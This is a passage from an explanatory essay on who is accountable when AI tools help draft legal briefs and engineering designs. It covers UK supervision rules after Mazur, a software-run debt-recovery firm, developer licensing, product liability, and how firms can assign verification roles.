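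The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued for a stricter rule. A solicitor would have to approve the documents before staff started any claim, even if the time limit was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. The regulator suggested an exception for simple cases, such as debt claims, in firms with rigorous systems, and the Law Society adopted it. The judges decided that the Act did not require this much prior approval. Some work needs approval before each step, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample may be enough.

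Birss relied partly on the fact that solicitors had delegated litigation to clerks since Victorian times. In *Myers v Elman* (1940), a solicitor had been away from his office for weeks at a time and had left a case to his managing clerk. The House of Lords held him responsible for the clerk's misconduct, even though the delegation was lawful.

However, a solicitor's name on the file is not enough. LexisNexis (2026) reports that Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but warned that an unauthorised person still commits an offence if they are actually running the case themselves, rather than acting on behalf of an authorised person.

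The judges left the details of supervision to the regulators. In June 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority expanded its guidance from 9 pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Solicitors may now delegate through a defined work process, as long as staff refer unusual issues upwards and the firm records its reasons for the design. One acceptable example is a personal injury practice where a solicitor supervises staff through structured workflows, regular meetings and quality checks. An unacceptable example is a solicitor with their own caseload who supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision guidance*, the supervisor should know something about each matter, monitor a meaningful sample, or both. Such arrangements are "necessary but not sufficient", because the firm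 must also make sure that they work.

The Court of Appeal did not decide how this applies to AI. Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council who runs a legal technology company, argues that the Act does not identify the point at which a tool begins, in substance, to run the case. He doubts that a solicitor is really conducting the litigation if a system chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing, while the solicitor gives each step only a nominal review. He compares the solicitor in that position to a fuse, which fails so that the rest of the circuit survives. In his view, a human reviewer is a real safeguard only if they have the capability, authority and time to exercise judgement.

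Datoo's argument goes further than the judgment, but it fits Lady Justice Andrews's warning. Software firms could cite the judgment in their favour, because it accepts that a solicitor need not see every routine document before it goes out. If a solicitor may check a sample of a clerk's debt claims, it is not obvious why sampling a program's claims would be unlawful. One difference is that a clerk's work usually changes slowly, while a program's can change with each update, so the solicitor would have to sample it again each time. Sampling would be unwise for legal citations, because *Mazur* concerned who may conduct litigation and did not relax a lawyer's duty to verify authorities.

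The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has proposed a rule that relies heavily on naming a responsible person. According to HSF Kramer's *Litigation Developments*, lawyers would not have to declare using AI for a statement of case or a written argument if it was clear who took professional responsibility for the document. For a trial witness statement, they would have to declare that AI had not generated the content. If a document names someone, a judge knows whom to question about an error. But the Illinois brief also had a responsible signatory, so a firm still has to decide who checks what.

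### A law firm built around one task

Garfield.Law, an English firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts, shows what a regulator may require when software does most of the work. Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law* describes a platform that lets users calculate what they are owed, write a letter demanding payment, issue a claim and apply for a default judgment. The founder, Philip Young, is the firm's named regulated solicitor.

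The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) says named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The system cannot propose case law, and it takes a step only after the client has approved it. The firm must carry insurance and agreed to closer oversight of claims during the launch. The Law Gazette reports that approving the firm took eight months.

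Much of the safety comes from the narrow task, because a system that never proposes case law cannot invent a case in a claim. Young is also in a much better position than most supervisors, because he founded the firm and can change the system or switch it off. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. A plumber who is owed £2,000 knows whether the customer has paid, but probably not whether the claim names the right legal entity or asks for the correct interest.

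At launch, Young was checking every output himself, which the Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the system became widely used. At 3 minutes each, 100 documents a day would take him 5 hours, and 1,000 would take 50. After *Mazur*, he could perhaps check only a sample of routine claims, but he would then be accountable for documents that no lawyer had read. If a larger company copied this arrangement and hired a junior solicitor as its named lawyer, but didn't let them change the software or limit the number of claims, that solicitor would be much closer to Datoo's fuse.

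An engineering firm could not easily copy this arrangement. Many American states license engineering firms and require each to name an engineer in responsible charge, but someone must also direct the work on every project. An engineer who saw only one in twenty generated designs could not seal the rest.

### Accountability for the people who build the tools

None of these designs holds the company that built the tool accountable, though its choices affect how often users encounter errors and how easily they notice them. In *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a licence for people who build commercial AI products. AI engineers would agree on technical and ethical standards and enforce them on each other, and those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

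Sharma's leading example is the hundreds of tools that developers released early in the COVID-19 pandemic to help diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease. Some went from construction to deployment within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma expects that engineers who could lose a licence would hesitate to sell such a tool. A licence could also help an engineer resist an employer, just as a structural engineer can refuse to seal an unsafe plan.

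NSPE has similarly recommended to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, that a licensed engineer or certified person take part in AI development, with the authority to approve or reject a project's methods.

It is hard to decide who would hold that authority over a legal or engineering tool. One company trains a general language model, another adds a legal database, and a law firm writes the instructions. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model, and none of them could have foreseen that someone would use it to design a particular drain. Licensing also works best where a profession agrees on what counts as competent work, and developers have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for a research tool. A licensed engineer would have little control if the company could release a product over their objection. The law would have to forbid release without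 the engineer's approval, as it forbids contractors to build certain structures from unsealed plans.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts liability on companies instead. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

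If a defect in a design tool caused a wall to collapse and injure a neighbour, the neighbour would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, though courts may presume either in some technically complex cases. The vendor could not reduce its liability to the neighbour by arguing that the engineer who sealed the design should have caught the error. But the directive covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, and only individuals can claim. A company that lost a lawsuit because of an invented case would have lost only money, so it would have to seek compensation from its lawyer or under its contract with the vendor.

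English law may eventually fill part of that gap. HSF Kramer reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has drafted a statement on when English law imposes liability for harm from AI. The draft deals mainly with negligence and covers economic as well as physical harm. It was still under consultation when HSF Kramer wrote.

### What licensing boards are discussing

American engineering boards have so far discussed how to judge the licensed user of a tool. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the newsletter of the national council of engineering boards, Chantell Cornett proposes a framework for complaints about AI-assisted work. Cornett is a public member of the Arizona board with more than 25 years in construction and forensic engineering. She treats AI as a tool that an engineer can choose or use badly, and compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous without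 a guard. She expects technology to keep moving faster than the law and thinks the main work now is building safeguards. She recommends using AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling before using it on anything an engineer seals.

Cornett proposes that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under appropriate oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Separating the choice of tool from its use is helpful because an engineer can check the output carefully and still have chosen an unsuitable program. But the framework assumes that the licensed engineer chose the tool. If an unlicensed manager bought it and required everyone to use it, the board could discipline only the engineer.

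In the same issue, the council's president, Elizabeth Beckett, imagines designing licensing from scratch and suggests portfolios of real work, peer assessment and continuing proof of skill. Her column isn't about AI, but continuing proof of skill would help a board find out whether an engineer can still do the work that a tool now does.

Both articles are opinions, and the council has not adopted either as policy. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the council's August meeting. None is listed as being about AI, but many are identified only by the number of the rule they would change.

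The Interorganizational Council on Regulation, which brings together the national licensing bodies for architecture, engineering and surveying, landscape architecture and interior design, has also issued principles on AI. According to Legal 500, both these principles and the guidance from individual professions stress that AI does not displace professional judgement and that a qualified person has to review its output. A common position is useful when an architect and an engineer work on the same building. But none of this guidance gives architects a single binding way to verify AI output, so each firm has to decide who does which check.

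### A court brief and a retaining wall

Suppose a law firm uses an AI tool to draft a brief that cites 60 authorities, and an engineering firm uses one to design a retaining wall 4 metres high. Each firm has a verifier who did not prepare the draft. The firms might divide the work as follows.

| Step | Court brief | Retaining-wall design |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | The partner lists the main arguments and the leading cases | The licensed engineer chooses the type of wall and sets the loads, soil strength and water level |
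| Draft | An associate runs the tool and edits its draft | A graduate engineer runs the tool and prepares the drawings |
| Check sources and inputs | A second associate opens all 60 authorities and compares them with the text | A second engineer compares the inputs with the borehole report and the current code |
| Look for omissions | The second associate searches separately for cases against the client | The second engineer recalculates the wall's stability and follows the water to its outlet |
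| Approve | The partner reads the brief and the record, resolves any doubts and signs | The licensed engineer reviews the design and the record, resolves any doubts and seals |
| Release | The partner authorises the filing | The licensed engineer sends the drawings to the contractor |
| Answer for errors | The partner answers to the court, and the firm to the client | The licensed engineer answers to the licensing board, and the firm to the client |

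The steps are similar, but the licensed engineer has to be involved earlier. The partner could skip the first step, correct the finished draft thoroughly and still sign it, whereas an engineer who skipped that step would probably not have been in responsible charge.

The check for omissions matters particularly for the wall. If the soil behind it is dry, weighs 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre and has a typical strength for sand, it pushes on each metre of wall with a force of about 48 kilonewtons. If the drainage fails and water fills the soil to the top, the total force rises to about 106 kilonewtons, most of it from the water. The tool could assume dry soil and leave out the drain, yet still produce a drawing with consistent dimensions and genuine code clauses. The second engineer would find this omission only by checking how water drains from behind the wall.

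The verifier's authority to stop work matters when they find a problem. Suppose that on the afternoon of the deadline, the second associate finds that case 34 does not support the brief's main argument. The associate records this and holds the brief. Only the partner can release it, and must write down whether the firm removed the case, changed the sentence or decided that the associate had misread the case. If the partner files the brief unchanged and the court finds the error, the record shows that the associate had reported it. Having to record the decision also makes the partner less likely to overrule the associate without reading case 34.

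### Whether extra reviewers weaken the check

A fair objection to adding roles is that each person may become less careful. The Illinois firm had several reviewers, and the drafter knew it. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60 per cent of errors and misses 40 per cent. If three independent reviewers each work as carefully, only 6.4 per cent of errors get through. But if each relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20 per cent, about 51 per cent get through, which is worse than with one careful reviewer. In this example, three reviewers do better than one only if each catches more than about 26 per cent.

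Firms can reduce this risk by giving reviewers different tasks. A lawyer who knows that nobody else will open the cases has less reason to relax than one of three lawyers all told to review the brief. It also helps to keep one person answerable outside the firm. A court or licensing board should not have to work out which of five names on a record to pursue, and an internal division of labour should not let the partner or licensed engineer escape responsibility. The verifier's duty would normally be to the firm, which can deal with a careless check itself, so the client need not sue a junior employee.

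The opposite danger is that the verifier becomes a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A firm could appoint a new associate as verifier, allow two hours to check 60 authorities and blame the associate when a false one gets through. The record would make this easier because the associate's name would be beside every check. The remedy is to also record how many hours the verifier asked for, how many the firm allowed and any check the verifier could not finish, so that the manager who set the schedule can be identified.

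A named verifier is the only one of the five designs that most firms could adopt immediately, and the Illinois case suggests it would fill a gap. Stop points are worth adding wherever a system can act without a person. Outside checks are expensive enough that firms should probably keep them for work where an error could kill someone or lose a case. Licensing one firm for one narrow task is promising in law but fits engineering poorly. Making toolmakers liable does little to help a professional catch an error, but it is the only design that pressures the people who can change the tool for everyone.

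### Asking who was supposed to check

Before a document goes out, a firm can test whether its roles are clear by separately asking each person who worked on it who was responsible for each check. In the Illinois firm, the drafter might have named her reviewers, while lead counsel might have named the drafter. If everyone gives the same name for every check on 45 of 50 documents, the firm can examine the other five. It can also compare the answers with database logs to see whether the named person opened the cases.

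Clear roles may not help teams catch more errors. To find out, researchers could give some teams a named verifier with specific checks and let other teams spend the same number of hours on general review, so that extra time couldn't explain any improvement. They would plant errors and count how many each group missed, how often verifiers held a document back, and how often managers overruled them. A verifier who receives dozens of planted errors in a year and never holds anything back either isn't checking or doesn't feel free to stop the work.

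It is harder to measure whether blame falls on the right person, because serious failures are rare. After each one, an independent panel that doesn't know whom the firm or regulator blamed could study the record, the schedule and the messages, and decide who had enough control to prevent the failure. If the panel repeatedly identified managers or vendors while verifiers received the penalties, the new role would be protecting the people who should be held accountable.

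Regulators could help by using information they already collect. The New Law Journal reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and that its investigations involve inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The total is a poor measure of whether supervision is improving, because better records would reveal more errors. The regulator would learn more by recording in each case whether the firm had assigned the failed check to anyone, whether that person had time to do it, and who could have stopped the work. Engineering boards could add the same three questions to their complaint files.
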